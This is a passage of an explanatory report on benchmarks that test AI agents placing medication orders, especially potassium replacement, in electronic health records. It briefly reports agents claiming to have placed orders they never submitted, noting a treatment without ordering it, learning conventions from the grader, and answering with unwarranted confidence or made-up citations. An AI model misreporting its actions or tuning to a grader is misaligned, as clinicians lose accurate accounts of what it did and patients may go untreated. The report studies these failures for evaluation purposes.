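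Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 did best of the twelve models in the first results, completing 209 of 300 tasks (69.67%). Stanford HAI lists GPT-4o at 64% and DeepSeek-V3, the best open model, at 62.67%. All of these models are now old. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 18%, while its predecessor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 62%. The newer model may have failed to put its requests or answers into the required form, which would count as a failure even if its clinical reasoning was sound. A difference in medical knowledge is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

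### From 70% to 98%

In *MedAgentBench v2*, Eric Chen, Postelnik and colleagues improved the score mainly by changing the tools and instructions given to the model. The original agent had to write each web request itself and often got the syntax wrong. The new version had a separate tool for each kind of request that handled the syntax, along with a calculator and a tool that put the final answer in the right format. A new system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each task, told the agent to restate the instruction, write a plan, and act only when every stated condition was met.

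With GPT-4.1 as the model, this agent completed 91% of the tasks. Chen and colleagues compare that figure with the best results from the first round, which came from older models, so some of the gain may be due to GPT-4.1 itself.

On the potassium tasks, the agent still sometimes ordered the next morning's blood test for patients whose potassium was normal, because it read the test as a separate request that applied to everyone. It made this mistake even though the system prompt tells it to treat both Y and Z as conditional in sentences of the form "if X, then do Y, and also do Z", which is almost exactly the form of the potassium instruction. Chen and colleagues concede that a human could plausibly misread the instruction too.

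The paper first says that the agent ordered an unnecessary blood test, but later says that it ordered potassium itself regardless of the level. The agent's written plan, which the paper reproduces, supports the first account, because it calls for potassium only if the level is low but for the test in every case. A success rate would count either error as one failed task, but the difference matters a great deal clinically. An extra blood test means another needle stick, while extra potassium could cause hyperkalemia in someone with poor kidney function.

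Chen and colleagues then gave the agent a memory. When the agent failed a task, a model received the instruction, the wrong output and the expected result, and wrote a correction of one to three sentences, which was added to the system prompt for later tasks. They planned to write memories from five failed tasks in each family and test the agent on the remaining tasks. With memories, the success rate rose to 98%, and to 100% in the potassium family.

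The 98% probably overstates how well the agent would handle unfamiliar work. The remaining tasks have the same wording as the failed ones and differ mostly in the patient, so a correction from one task nearly answers the next. The instructions for writing memories also direct the model to consider what the grading function tests. One resulting memory is a rule to treat a missing HbA1c result as more than a year old, return −1, and order a new test. The agent learned this convention from the grader, and though it is sensible, another hospital might prefer a different one. The score may even include the tasks that the memories came from. Chen and colleagues report 96.67% on the four families that need the most steps, which matches 116 of 120 tasks, and 120 would be all of the tasks in those families.

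Once the HbA1c memory was in the prompt, the agent also stopped ordering the unnecessary potassium tests, although the memory doesn't mention potassium. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent was learning how users phrase their instructions, but it's a single observation. It also means that a correction about a diabetes test changed how the agent handled potassium. The change was an improvement, but it could have made the agent worse, so a hospital that corrected its agent on one task would need to retest it on the others. Chen and colleagues want physicians to check what the agent is learning, and each memory to be traceable to the correction that produced it.

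They also created 300 new tasks, which are a fairer test because the person who ran the agent had not seen them beforehand and did not adjust the agent to suit them. Another language model, o3, proposed tasks based on two patients' records. A physician chose the ten most clinically relevant, and the team made 30 versions of each by swapping in random patients. In one task, the patient has an underactive thyroid, and the agent has to find two high readings at least a month apart, prescribe levothyroxine, and order repeat tests in six weeks. None of the examples in the paper is an electrolyte task.

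The agent completed 266 of the 300 new tasks (88.67%). Some failures were trivial, such as returning −1 once instead of twice when a task asked for two averages and there were no data for either. Others would matter on a ward. In one task, the agent had to stop every drug that lengthens the QT interval, a change in the heart's electrical cycle that can lead to dangerous rhythms. It canceled one order for ondansetron, a nausea drug, but missed another that gave the drug's name only as free text, without a code. An agent replacing potassium could similarly overlook an existing potassium order and double the dose.

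After reporting these errors, Chen and colleagues recommend that agents present medication orders as suggestions and that a physician make the final decision. On Liu and Liu's scale, that is advisory support (A1) or human-confirmed execution (A2). The agent was quick and cheap enough to run on every result. On a sample of tasks, it took between 8 and 21 seconds on average and cost between 1 and 7 cents.

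### Few of the tasks require a drug

MedAgentBench has 60 tasks in which the agent must decide whether to order an electrolyte, 30 for magnesium and 30 for potassium. Ghafouri (2026) reports in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* that only three tasks in the whole benchmark require a medication order. If that count is right, the correct action in the other 57 electrolyte tasks is to order no drug.

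An agent that never ordered any electrolyte would therefore act correctly in 95% of these tasks, the accuracy that Chen and colleagues say clinical agents must exceed, but it would leave every patient who needed treatment untreated. Three tasks out of 300 are worth one percentage point of the overall score, so an agent could get every drug order wrong and still score 99%. The 100% that Chen and colleagues report for the potassium family can include at most three potassium doses.

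The 57 tasks have some value because a clinical agent needs to leave patients with normal levels alone. Doctors in the Pennsylvania hospitals that Prasad and colleagues studied gave most of their potassium to patients whose levels weren't low. But the tasks mostly test whether an agent avoids unnecessary orders. They are a weaker test of whether it omits necessary orders, the error that the pharmacist and nurse are least able to catch.

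To study medication errors, Ghafouri had to add 15 tasks about patients who did need magnesium or potassium. Two open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), gpt-oss 120B and Qwen3 32B, attempted all 315 tasks twice. The benchmark's grader passed 48% of gpt-oss 120B's runs and 45% of Qwen3 32B's.

The models seem to have done much worse on medication orders than their success rate of nearly half would suggest. Ghafouri needed a set of fully correct runs and used the models' own where possible, but wrote scripts when no suitable run existed. Of the 34 correct runs that included a medication order, 32 were scripted, so the models had produced almost no usable drug orders. Better models with better tools would probably do better.

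The grader also checks little of how an agent reaches its decision. Ghafouri took 38 correct runs in which the agent had looked up a laboratory result before placing an order, and resubmitted them with the lookup deleted. The grader passed all 38. It also passed unaltered runs that lacked a necessary lookup. In nine of 587 passed runs, the agent correctly placed no order but had never retrieved the result that would justify leaving the patient untreated. That is a small share, but those agents were right by luck, and the same omission could leave a patient with a potassium of 2.4 untreated.

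Ghafouri's stricter checker found at least one fault in a quarter of the 1,260 runs. The most common faults were missing laboratory checks, incorrect orders, and claims to have placed orders that the agent never submitted. Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026) argue in *How to benchmark medical AI agents* that benchmarks should assess an agent's reasoning, the safety of its process, and its use of resources, as well as its final output.

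Another limitation is that MedAgentBench never carries out the orders. Its server acknowledges a write request but doesn't save it, so the agent can't reopen the record to check that the order is there, and the blood test it ordered for 8 a.m. the next day never produces a result. The benchmark therefore tests potassium replacement only up to the order, and leaves out the follow-up, when someone would see that the level has risen too far or hasn't moved.

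MedAgentBench's instructions are also much more explicit than a clinician's would be. Chen and colleagues point out that doctors tend to give short instructions and expect others to fill in the rest. An agent working without review might get no instruction at all, only a new result. It would have to recognize that a result of 3.1 needs attention, find the hospital's rule, and decide whether the rule suits this patient. MedAgentBench's instructions cover all of that, so the agent only has to compare a number with 3.5 and multiply, which a rule engine can do without error.

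### Longer tasks in a working record

In an October 2026 article for Stanford HAI, Nigam Shah and Jonathan Chen describe three years of building increasingly hard and realistic tests of medical AI. One of the harder tests is *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026). Chen and Kameron Black also co-wrote it, so much of the evidence on agents in health records comes from one overlapping group at Stanford.

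PhysicianBench has 100 tasks based on electronic consultations at Stanford. In these consultations, a primary care doctor sends a specialist a written question, and the specialist reads the patient's record and replies with advice on tests, treatment or referral. The tasks cover 21 specialties, and each needs 27 tool calls on average. An agent might have to read through several years of notes, calculate a risk score, prescribe a drug, order a scan, and write up its plan. Eleven physicians reviewed the tasks.

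Orders in PhysicianBench do change the test record. Each task runs in its own copy of an EHR, which saves whatever the agent writes, and the grading software then searches the record for the order. Liu and colleagues divided the tasks into 670 checkpoints, such as whether the agent found a certain result or prescribed a dose in the right range. Software grades some checkpoints, and a language model helps grade others. The researchers ran each of twelve models three times.

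| Model | Tasks completed in a single run | Completed in at least one of three runs | Completed in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 57.4% | 28.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 41.5% | 18.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 37.9% | 18.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (best open model) | 18.7% | 27.9% | 6.0% |

These results date from May 2026, and newer models may well do better. The last column is probably the most important for a hospital, which can't choose the best of three attempts once an order has reached a patient.

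GPT-5.5 completed 46% of the tasks. A task counts as complete only if the agent does everything it requires, and many of the failures were omissions rather than dangerous advice. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.6 in detail and found that the agents more commonly had the right general idea but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Neither often reached a wrong conclusion. A clinician reading a draft potassium order could add a missing repeat test in seconds, but such omissions are serious if nobody reviews the order.

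Errors in clinical reasoning accounted for about half of all failed checkpoints, averaged over the twelve models. Another 19% were failures to carry out an action, and that share was similar for strong and weak models. In most of these failures by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, the agent wrote the correct action in its note but never created the order.

For potassium, an agent might write "replace with 40 mEq by mouth" in a note but never place the order. That may be worse than a plain omission, because a doctor who reads that replacement is under way may move on, while one who finds a potassium of 3.1 and no comment will probably do something about it. Ordinary software could catch many of these cases by comparing the note with the orders, so this is one of the easier errors to fix.

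The comparison also suggests that GPT-5.5 did better because it made more tool calls (about 42 per task, against 25 for Opus 4.6) and kept closer to what it found in the record. In one case, Opus 4.6 stated that a patient wasn't taking a drug to reduce stomach acid, although the record listed one, pantoprazole. An agent that made the same kind of error about spironolactone, a diuretic that raises potassium, could give a full dose of replacement potassium to a patient who should get less or none.

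PhysicianBench doesn't directly measure potassium replacement. Most of its tasks are much harder than correcting a potassium level of 3.1, so an agent that fails them might still manage electrolytes well. Its cases come from outpatient consultations, and Liu and colleagues leave inpatient work and medication management for future versions. The closest task group is kidney and urinary medicine, where GPT-5.5 completed 29.2% of its attempts and the three Claude models completed 33.3%. Judging by the percentages, that group has only eight tasks, which is too few to rank the models.

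### MIRA and its referees

MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action), which Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues described in *Nature* in June 2026, handles a whole emergency visit. Nature Asia's press summary, *人工知能:患者管理のための医療用AIモデル* (2026), reports that it performs at least as well as physicians. *Nature*'s *Peer Review File* (2026), which contains the referees' comments and the team's replies, shows more clearly what that comparison involved.

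MIRA uses GPT-4o and works through FHIR. It questions a second language model, which simulates a patient by answering from a real patient's record. It then requests examination findings, orders blood tests and scans, makes a diagnosis, prescribes drugs, requests procedures, and decides whether to admit the patient. The 574 cases came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of American hospital records, and covered eight diagnoses, including appendicitis, pneumonia and pancreatic cancer.

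MIRA did better than six physicians who worked through 311 of the cases in the same simulated system. Four of the six were residents, and none was a board-certified emergency physician. After the referees objected, the team added four board-certified physicians with 7 to 11 years of experience, and MIRA outperformed them as well. Adding physicians could not address one referee's deeper objection that the task suited software better than people because a doctor's work is more than typing into a record system.

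In the first draft, MIRA matched 94.6% of the drugs that patients had been taking before admission, and the physicians matched 5.1%. Almost all of this gap came from the scoring. The team had told MIRA to list every drug, while physicians often wrote "continue home meds", which is normal practice but earned no credit under the metric. Once the team gave credit for that phrase, the board-certified physicians differed from the hospital record in only 11.5% of decisions. One referee asked whether these differences were errors at all, since doctors can reasonably choose different treatments.

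In the first draft, MIRA also did well on the details of these prescriptions, matching the dose in 95.6% of cases and the route in 96.3%. But another referee pointed out that this task mostly requires getting information from the simulated patient and copying it correctly. Continuing someone's blood pressure tablets doesn't require choosing a new dose based on a laboratory result and kidney function, as replacing potassium does.

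The first draft's main measures left out drug interactions and dose adjustments for poor kidney function, two of the main factors in whether a potassium order is safe. The team then checked safety by hand in about 56 cases, which a referee considered too few for an autonomous agent, and later extended the safety evaluation to the full set. They acknowledged that MIRA occasionally prescribed the same drug twice. They had originally measured only how many of the right drugs MIRA ordered, with no penalty for extra ones, and they expanded the analysis when a referee asked about over-ordering. Duplicate orders are more dangerous for potassium than for a vitamin, because ordering 40 mEq of potassium twice gives the patient 80 mEq.

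MIRA requested 51.1% of the blood tests available in the records, compared with 34.6% for the first group of physicians. A referee worried that an agent could be more accurate just by ordering more tests, which would raise costs and produce more incidental findings. The team replied that the extra orders were for blood tests, not scans. More blood tests would make potassium replacement somewhat safer, but each one needs a nurse or phlebotomist, so on a ward they would use up some of the labor the agent was supposed to save.

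The referees' remaining doubts were about the data. A patient simulated from a discharge summary gives a clearer account than a frightened person in an emergency department, and the team had excluded cases with an unclear diagnosis. MIMIC-IV is public, so GPT-4o may have seen some of the records during training. When MIRA requested a test that the original doctors had not ordered, the system could only return "N/A". The referees were eventually satisfied, and one wrote that testing on real patients would be a separate study.

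Jakob Kather, who led the work, compares such agents to an airplane's autopilot in a statement from his research center, the EKFZ for Digital Health in Dresden. But an agent replacing potassium on a general ward would lack the continuous readings that an autopilot receives.

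## Can a model choose a safe dose when the case is complicated?

One patient with a potassium level of 3.1 can need 80 mEq while another needs none. The right dose depends on the patient's kidneys, other drugs, doses already given and other facts that MedAgentBench's rule ignores. In *Don't stop the heart*, a preprint from June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5-chat answered questions about 20 more-realistic potassium cases. It got 45% right, or 65% when given written dosing principles. The scores are hard to interpret because clinicians often disagreed about the right treatment, but the study also found considerable potential for harm in the model's answers.

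### Two patients with a potassium of 3.1

The heart failure patient from the ward round described earlier is losing potassium because of furosemide, but otherwise has normal kidney function and can swallow. Another patient on the same ward has kidney failure, passes almost no urine, and three times a week has dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood. Both have a potassium of 3.1, which the lab flags as low.

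The heart failure patient should probably get potassium by mouth. The starting adult dose on the FDA label for potassium chloride oral solution is 40 to 100 mEq a day, split into two to five doses of no more than 40 mEq each, and the maximum is 200 mEq a day. The doctor's order of 40 mEq in the morning and 40 in the evening is within these limits. MedAgentBench's rule exceeds the single-dose limit whenever potassium is below 3.1.

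It is harder to predict how far 80 mEq will raise the potassium level. AMBOSS's *Electrolyte repletion*, an online reference for clinicians, gives a rise of about 0.1 mEq/L for each 10 mEq given into a vein. If potassium by mouth worked equally well, 80 mEq would bring the patient to 3.9 mEq/L, but furosemide will remove some of the potassium. The response also varies between patients. *Estimation of Potassium Changes Following Potassium Supplements*, which used data from 683 intensive care patients, estimates the effect of a dose from the patient's age, creatinine, and need for a ventilator or for drugs that support blood pressure. Potassium therefore needs to be measured again even after a well-chosen dose.

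For the dialysis patient, the agent should first check when the nurse drew the blood. Dialysis removes potassium from the blood faster than the cells can replace it, so the level is lowest right after a session and rises over the next few hours without treatment. A level of 3.1 just after a session may need no potassium. Before a session, when potassium has had two days to build up, the same level would be surprising. It might mean that the patient has had severe diarrhea or has stopped eating, and then a small dose could be right.

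Pfizer's *Prescribing Information* for intravenous potassium, revised in January 2026, lists kidney failure as a contraindication (a reason not to give the drug). A label for oral potassium on DrugCentral, a public drug database, allows its use in patients with poor kidney function but advises starting at the low end of the dosing range and testing often. Vanderbilt's nurse protocol excludes dialysis patients, so a nurse would call a doctor. An agent that followed all three would never order intravenous potassium for this patient and would leave any oral dose to a doctor.

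A wrong dose might not look dangerous at first. By AMBOSS's rule of thumb, 80 mEq would take the dialysis patient to 3.9 as well. But this patient's kidneys can't remove any excess, the level may already be rising after dialysis, and, according to the label on DrugCentral, an ordinary diet adds another 50 to 100 mEq a day. If nurses usually drew blood just after dialysis, an agent could see a low level three times a week and order potassium each time, shortly before the level rose on its own. Even a level of 6.5 to 8.0 may show only in a blood test and on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, according to the same label.

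A hospital could tell its agent to leave patients with poor kidney function to a doctor, but it would have to decide what counts as poor. The Vanderbilt protocol described earlier excludes patients whose kidney function is below 20 mL/min. VUMC's *Guidelines for Electrolyte Replacement*, from the same medical center, sets the limit at 30 and also excludes anyone with acute kidney injury. A patient at 25 would qualify only under the first. One document may be an older version, but an agent that searched the hospital's files for the rule could find either.

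### Route and infusion rate

If the heart failure patient couldn't swallow, the potassium might have to go into a vein. For potassium levels above 2.5, Pfizer's label allows at most 10 mEq an hour, in fluid containing up to 40 mEq per liter. An 80 mEq dose would therefore take at least eight hours and two liters of fluid. But this patient is taking furosemide to get rid of fluid, and the same label warns that infusions can cause fluid overload and pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs). An agent that replaced the oral dose with an equal intravenous one could make the heart failure worse, even if the amount of potassium was right.

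A more concentrated solution needs less fluid but usually has to go through a central line. Houston Methodist's *Acute Care Electrolyte Replacement* (2026), a set of ready-made orders, includes one for potassium levels of 3.5 to 3.7 that gives 20 mEq in 100 mL over at least an hour, by central line only. That is five times the concentration and up to twice the rate that Pfizer's label allows at that level. Another manufacturer's label, reproduced on the clinician website Medthority, allows up to 400 mEq per liter through a central line but sets a usual maximum rate of 10 mEq an hour. AMBOSS lists maximum rates of 20 mEq an hour through an ordinary line and 40 through a central one. An agent that looked up the maximum rate could find 10, 20 or 40 mEq an hour, and would also need to know which kind of line the patient has.

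The Houston Methodist order gives its potassium range in mEq/L in one place and in mEq/dL in another, and the second unit would make the levels ten times higher. A nurse would recognize this as a typing error, and a language model probably would too, but a rule engine might not catch it if a programmer had copied the wrong unit.

In an emergency, when potassium is below 2.0 and the patient has ECG changes or paralysis, Pfizer's label allows up to 40 mEq an hour and 400 mEq in a day, with continuous heart monitoring. It gives no specific rate for a level of 2.3, so a doctor would choose one by examining the patient and looking at the ECG. According to the label, repeated ECGs should be the main guide to potassium treatment, especially for patients taking digoxin and related drugs. An agent that reads only laboratory values would lack that guide.

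### What else could change the order

Magnesium, other drugs, recent doses and the condition of the blood sample could each change what either patient needs.

| What the agent finds | Heart failure patient | Dialysis patient |
|---|---|---|
| Low magnesium | Replace it too, because potassium alone may not work | Ask a doctor, because failing kidneys also retain magnesium |
| Spironolactone on the drug list | Give less potassium or none, and retest sooner | Order no potassium and alert a doctor |
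| A 40 mEq dose given after the blood draw | Retest before ordering more | Retest and alert a doctor |
| Burst red cells in the sample | Repeat the test at once, because the true level may be lower | Repeat the test at once, and order nothing until a doctor has seen it |

Spironolactone is a difficult case because the label for oral potassium gives two different instructions. The label text on DrugCentral says not to combine potassium with potassium-sparing diuretics, which include spironolactone, but then lists spironolactone by name among drugs that only require close monitoring. Software would block or allow the order depending on which instruction it was built on.

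Doctors often give spironolactone to people with heart failure, so an agent would meet this conflict regularly. In POTCAST, a randomized trial in people with implanted defibrillators, researchers deliberately gave some participants potassium supplements together with a drug of spironolactone's type. *Potassium-increasing regimens in patients at high risk of ventricular arrhythmias*, a 2026 analysis of that trial, found potassium of 5.5 or higher in 4% of them, compared with 3% of those taking supplements alone. The groups were too small to rule out an important difference, but the result suggests that some patients can take both if someone keeps testing their blood. Irizarry-Nieves, Irizarry-Nieves and Rodriguez-Cintron (2025), in *Following the Hyperkalemia Trail*, note that high potassium is especially common in people with heart failure or kidney disease. A heart failure patient with normal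 creatinine may therefore still be at risk from an overdose.

To account for recent doses, the agent mostly has to check whether they came after the blood draw. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 5:00, the night doctor orders 40 mEq of potassium at 5:30, and the lab releases a potassium result of 3.1 at 6:00. The result is new to the agent, but it shows the patient's level before the dose. If the agent orders another 40 mEq, the patient gets 80 mEq in a short time for a deficit that nobody has remeasured. The agent also has to count potassium in drips and liquid feeds toward the daily limit.

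A potassium reading of 3.1 from a sample with burst red cells might mean a true level of 2.7, at which Vanderbilt's nurses must call the provider immediately. If a nurse draws blood from an arm with a drip running, the fluid dilutes the sample and the potassium may instead look too low.

Whether these facts come from coded fields or written notes, the agent then has to combine them into one order.

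### GPT-5-chat and 20 potassium cases

*Don't stop the heart* tested a model on choosing potassium doses. A panel of clinicians wrote a set of dosing principles and 20 cases meant to reflect the complexity of potassium replacement. The researchers gave each case to GPT-5-chat three times with the principles and three times without. They asked it for a potassium goal, a dose, a route, a schedule for repeat tests, and anything else to do at the same time. They also asked how confident it was and how complex it thought the case was.

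| | Without the principles | With the principles |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 45% | 65% |
| Total errors | 165 | 104 |
| Responses given with high confidence | 100% | 100% |
| Cases the model called highly complex | 76% | 80% |

The error counts seem to come from 300 graded answers in each column: five clinical questions on 20 cases, with three runs each. If so, the model answered 45% of the questions correctly without the principles (165 errors, or 2.75 per run) and about 65% with them (104 errors, or 1.7 per run). With the principles, it could have answered all five questions correctly in at most 39 of the 60 runs, if all the errors fell in the other 21. The true number is probably much lower.

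The 45% score may somewhat understate the model's ability. Without the principles, the model lacked the panel's potassium target, which could have been 3.5 or 4.0, so a reasonable answer based on another hospital's practice might have been marked wrong. The 65% score is more informative because a hospital would give its agent the local rules. Even with the principles, GPT-5-chat got about a third of the answers wrong.

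Errors were most common in the dose and in the other actions to take at the same time, which might include replacing magnesium or stopping a drug. A wrong dose is the most direct danger to the patient. Leaving out the other actions resembles the omissions that Liu and colleagues found in PhysicianBench. For example, an agent could order a sensible 40 mEq of potassium for the heart failure patient but leave a low magnesium untreated, and the potassium could be 3.1 again the next day.

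The researchers also scored how much harm each error could do. The potential harm was considerable in both conditions, but notably less severe with the principles. The harm score matters more to a hospital than the accuracy figure, in which an unnecessary repeat test and an overdose each count as one error.

GPT-5-chat expressed high confidence in every response, including the wrong ones, even though it rated most of the cases as highly complex. If a hospital had instructed the agent to call a doctor whenever its confidence was low, the agent would not have called one for any of these cases.

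The researchers wrote the facts of each case into the question, so GPT-5-chat did not have to search a patient's record for them. An agent on a ward would have to find the creatinine and the dialysis schedule first, and could miss them. But it could also use a calculator or look up the drug label.

Nobody seems to have published results for newer models on the same 20 cases. GPT-5-chat dates from 2025, and its successors may well do better. Repeating the 120 model runs would be quick, but clinicians would have to grade the new answers. Until someone does that, the study is good evidence that a capable 2025 model was unsafe at this task, but we can't infer much from it about the best current models.

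### Tests with other drugs

Language models also give unreliable doses of other drugs for patients with kidney failure. Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues asked freely available models for antibiotic doses for patients with acute kidney injury who were on continuous dialysis (*User Beware*, a 2026 case series). The doses varied widely and often differed from the team's own conclusions from the published evidence. The models presented them confidently, sometimes with made-up citations. A case series covers too few patients to establish an error rate, but the pattern matches the potassium study.

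Better instructions seem to help with more than potassium. Doctors who switch a patient from one opioid to another have to calculate an equivalent dose, and a mistake can cause an overdose or leave the patient in pain. Marton, Corpman and colleagues report in *Prompt-engineering improves clinical safety of large language models for opioid equipotency conversion* that carefully worded prompts made the models' conversions safer. This fits the rise from 45% to 65% in the potassium study. But neither a better prompt nor a set of principles shows that the remaining errors are rare or mild enough to go without review.

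*APRIL* (2025) is more encouraging, though it addresses a narrower question. It reports that language models accurately predicted laboratory values, including potassium, for patients in the MIMIC-IV hospital database. The aim was to estimate what would have happened if doctors had given a different dose, which Prasad and colleagues could not tell from their records. Accurate predictions would also help an agent choose a dose. But the size of the error varied widely between models, and it also varied with patients' age and gender in no consistent pattern. A hospital would therefore have to test the exact model it planned to use, on patients like its own. Even then, a model that predicts well for typical patients could be badly wrong about a rare case, such as a patient whose kidneys failed overnight.

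### What counts as the right answer

For *Don't stop the heart*, 54 practicing clinicians also reviewed the 20 cases and the dosing guideline. They agreed "highly" or "somewhat" with the guideline's recommended management in 66.8% of the evaluations and did not endorse it in the other third.

That figure is close to the model's 65%, but the clinicians rated a plan someone else had written, while GPT-5-chat had to produce its own answers. A fair comparison would ask clinicians the same five questions and grade their answers the same way. They would probably lose marks too, and without knowing how many, it is hard to say how far the model falls short of ordinary practice.

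Much of the disagreement between sources is harmless. For a patient with healthy kidneys and a potassium of 3.6, AMBOSS advises that treatment is generally unnecessary. The University of Wisconsin's 2017 hospital guideline, *Electrolytes*, recommends 20 mEq by mouth. Houston Methodist's order set specifies 20 mEq intravenously, and Vanderbilt's table lists 40 mEq by mouth. A benchmark that used any one of these as its answer key would mark the other three wrong, though none of the four is likely to hurt this patient if the nurse follows it as written.

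Clinicians can also disagree because the right target depends on the patient. The Hospitalist's *Mount Sinai Med-Lit Review* summarizes POTCAST, a trial that randomly assigned 1,200 people with implanted defibrillators to standard care or to treatment aimed at a potassium of 4.5 to 5.0. Over a median of about three years, 22.7% of the higher-target group died, had a dangerous heart rhythm or had another serious event counted by the trial, compared with 29.2% of the standard-care group. High potassium was more common in the higher-target group (3% against 0.2%), and low potassium was less common (6% against 13%). For people like these, a target of 4.0 may be too low. Yet in the study of patients with high blood pressure described earlier, levels of 4.7 to 5.0 were associated with a higher risk of death. POTCAST is stronger evidence because it was randomized, but its participants took tablets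 or changed their diet over months, so it doesn't settle what a ward should do on a given morning.

A better test would accept a range of doses and fail only those outside it. For the heart failure patient, a grader could accept 40 to 100 mEq by mouth over the day, in doses of no more than 40 mEq. It could also accept a plan to wait and retest, because the evidence that treating mild cases helps is weak. More than 200 mEq in a day, or a rapid infusion through an ordinary line, would count as dangerous. For the dialysis patient, any intravenous order without a doctor's involvement would be dangerous, even at a modest dose. A hospital could use software to block orders that break some of these limits.

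A test of whether models choose safe doses would first have to define the limits. Houston Methodist's order for 20 mEq an hour exceeds the usual limit on Pfizer's label, but the hospital has presumably judged it safe through a central line. So a grader can't fail every order that exceeds a drug label. It has to account for the hospital's own rules and the patient's circumstances, which makes it harder to build one test for all hospitals. *A Three-Tier Operational Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, from June 2026, begins to address the related problem of severity. It tests models against the standards used to certify hospital ordering systems and scores the highest-stakes decisions separately from routine alerts.

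Experts also disagree about which errors are serious. In *Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors and Developing Safeguards*, a 2026 study, seven specialists in intensive care or medication safety rated the harm from 47 reported potassium errors. They reached consensus on 42, but their ratings matched the original classifications for only 25 of the 47. Where the ratings differed, the specialists usually considered the error more severe.

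The study measured this agreement with kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.76 for omitted potassium and 0.64 for a wrong infusion rate, but only 0.14 for a wrong dose and 0 for potassium given despite a contraindication. These values are rough because the 47 errors were spread over seven types. They still suggest that graders can score the harm from omitted potassium and wrong infusion rates fairly consistently, but that the score for a wrong dose, or for potassium given to the dialysis patient, may depend heavily on the grader.

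## Does an agent give the same order every time, and does it notice its own mistakes?

Even where graders agree on a safe dose, an agent may order it on one attempt and leave it out on the next. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same record and instruction can lead to different orders. MedAgentBench gives an agent one attempt at each task, so the 98% that Chen and colleagues report doesn't measure how often orders change between attempts. When researchers compared repeated orders, two small models often ordered different things for the same patient. Agents also tend to miss errors that no tool reports, such as being given another patient's record.

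### From one attempt to ten

Researchers measure consistency with pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and errors are independent (one failure doesn't make another more likely), then:

pass^k = p^k

An agent with a 98% success rate would place ten correct orders in a row about 82% of the time (0.98^10), and 100 in a row about 13% of the time. The calculation is the same for repeated attempts at one task and for orders for different patients.

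An agent's errors may not be independent from one attempt to the next. Suppose one agent fails at random, with a 2% chance of error for any patient, while a second always fails for, and only for, the 2% of patients who are on dialysis. Both score about 98% on a single attempt. Over ten attempts per patient, the first gets all ten right for about 82% of patients and the second for 98%. The second agent is more consistent, but it would give dialysis patients the wrong treatment every time. Its error is easier to find in testing, provided the test includes dialysis patients.

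The best repeated-run results for leading models come from Liu and colleagues' three runs of PhysicianBench. GPT-5.5 had a 46.3% success rate in a single run and completed 28% of the tasks in all three. If its errors were independent and every task equally hard, it would have completed only about 10% in all three, so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks.

Results still varied a lot between runs. GPT-5.5 succeeded in some runs and failed in others on about 29 of the 100 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so on about 23. Some of this variation may be minor, because an agent can fail a whole task by leaving out one safety warning. The scores also don't show whether the agent ordered a different drug or dose from one run to the next.

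Errors in a hospital can also share a cause, such as a heavy workload. Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, gave language models batches of 5 to 80 tasks, including dosing tasks. When a single agent handled the whole batch, accuracy fell from 73.1% with 5 tasks to 16.6% with 80. When a coordinating agent gave each task to a separate agent, accuracy fell only from 90.6% to 65.3%. An agent that received all of a hospital's early-morning potassium results in one batch might therefore make many errors on the same morning, and the 82% figure does not account for this.

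### The same tasks, five times each

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes whether an agent succeeds consistently from whether it takes similar steps each time. Neither measure is enough for clinical orders. An agent could fail a potassium task twice, once by ordering nothing and once by ordering double the dose, and both failures would get the same score.

*Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the orders themselves. The study used 50 MedAgentBench tasks, ten from each of the five families in which an agent may have to write to the record. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, ran each task five times with identical inputs at each of two temperatures, for a total of 1,000 runs. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. At 0.05 the model almost always picks the most likely word, and at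 0.7 its choices vary much more.

If the agent never orders anything in a task, there are no orders to compare. The table therefore counts only tasks in which the agent sent a write request in at least one of its five runs.

| | Qwen, 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any order | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
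| Agent ordered in some runs but not others | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| A code, value, drug or dose changed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Pass or fail changed | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 |

Llama at 0.7 was the least consistent, with different orders in all 43 tasks. In a typical one of these tasks, two runs had a 78% chance of producing different orders, compared with 8% for Qwen at 0.05. The clinical content changed in 28 tasks, mostly in the code for a test or measurement (23 tasks) or in a recorded value (18). The medication changed in five tasks and the dose in three. Few of the 50 tasks require a drug, so the low count for doses is not very reassuring.

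Some of the changes between runs make no clinical sense. In one task, Llama had to record a blood pressure of 118/77. In one run it entered "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure, the higher number. In another it entered 118 under the code for diastolic pressure, the lower number, and in a third it correctly entered 77 there. In a magnesium task, one run produced an order for a gram of magnesium, while another produced a record of a measurement instead of a drug order.

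Much of this variation did not show up in the pass-or-fail score. In 22 of Llama's 43 tasks at 0.7, the agent failed all five runs, but its orders differed from run to run.

The potassium tasks are less informative than the totals suggest. Qwen never ordered anything in them, so it passed only the runs in which no order was needed (40% to 46%). Llama at 0.7 ordered something in seven of the ten potassium tasks, but its orders differed between runs in all seven, and it passed none of its 50 potassium runs. Because Llama was incompetent at these tasks as well as erratic, its results are weak evidence of how consistently a competent agent would dose potassium.

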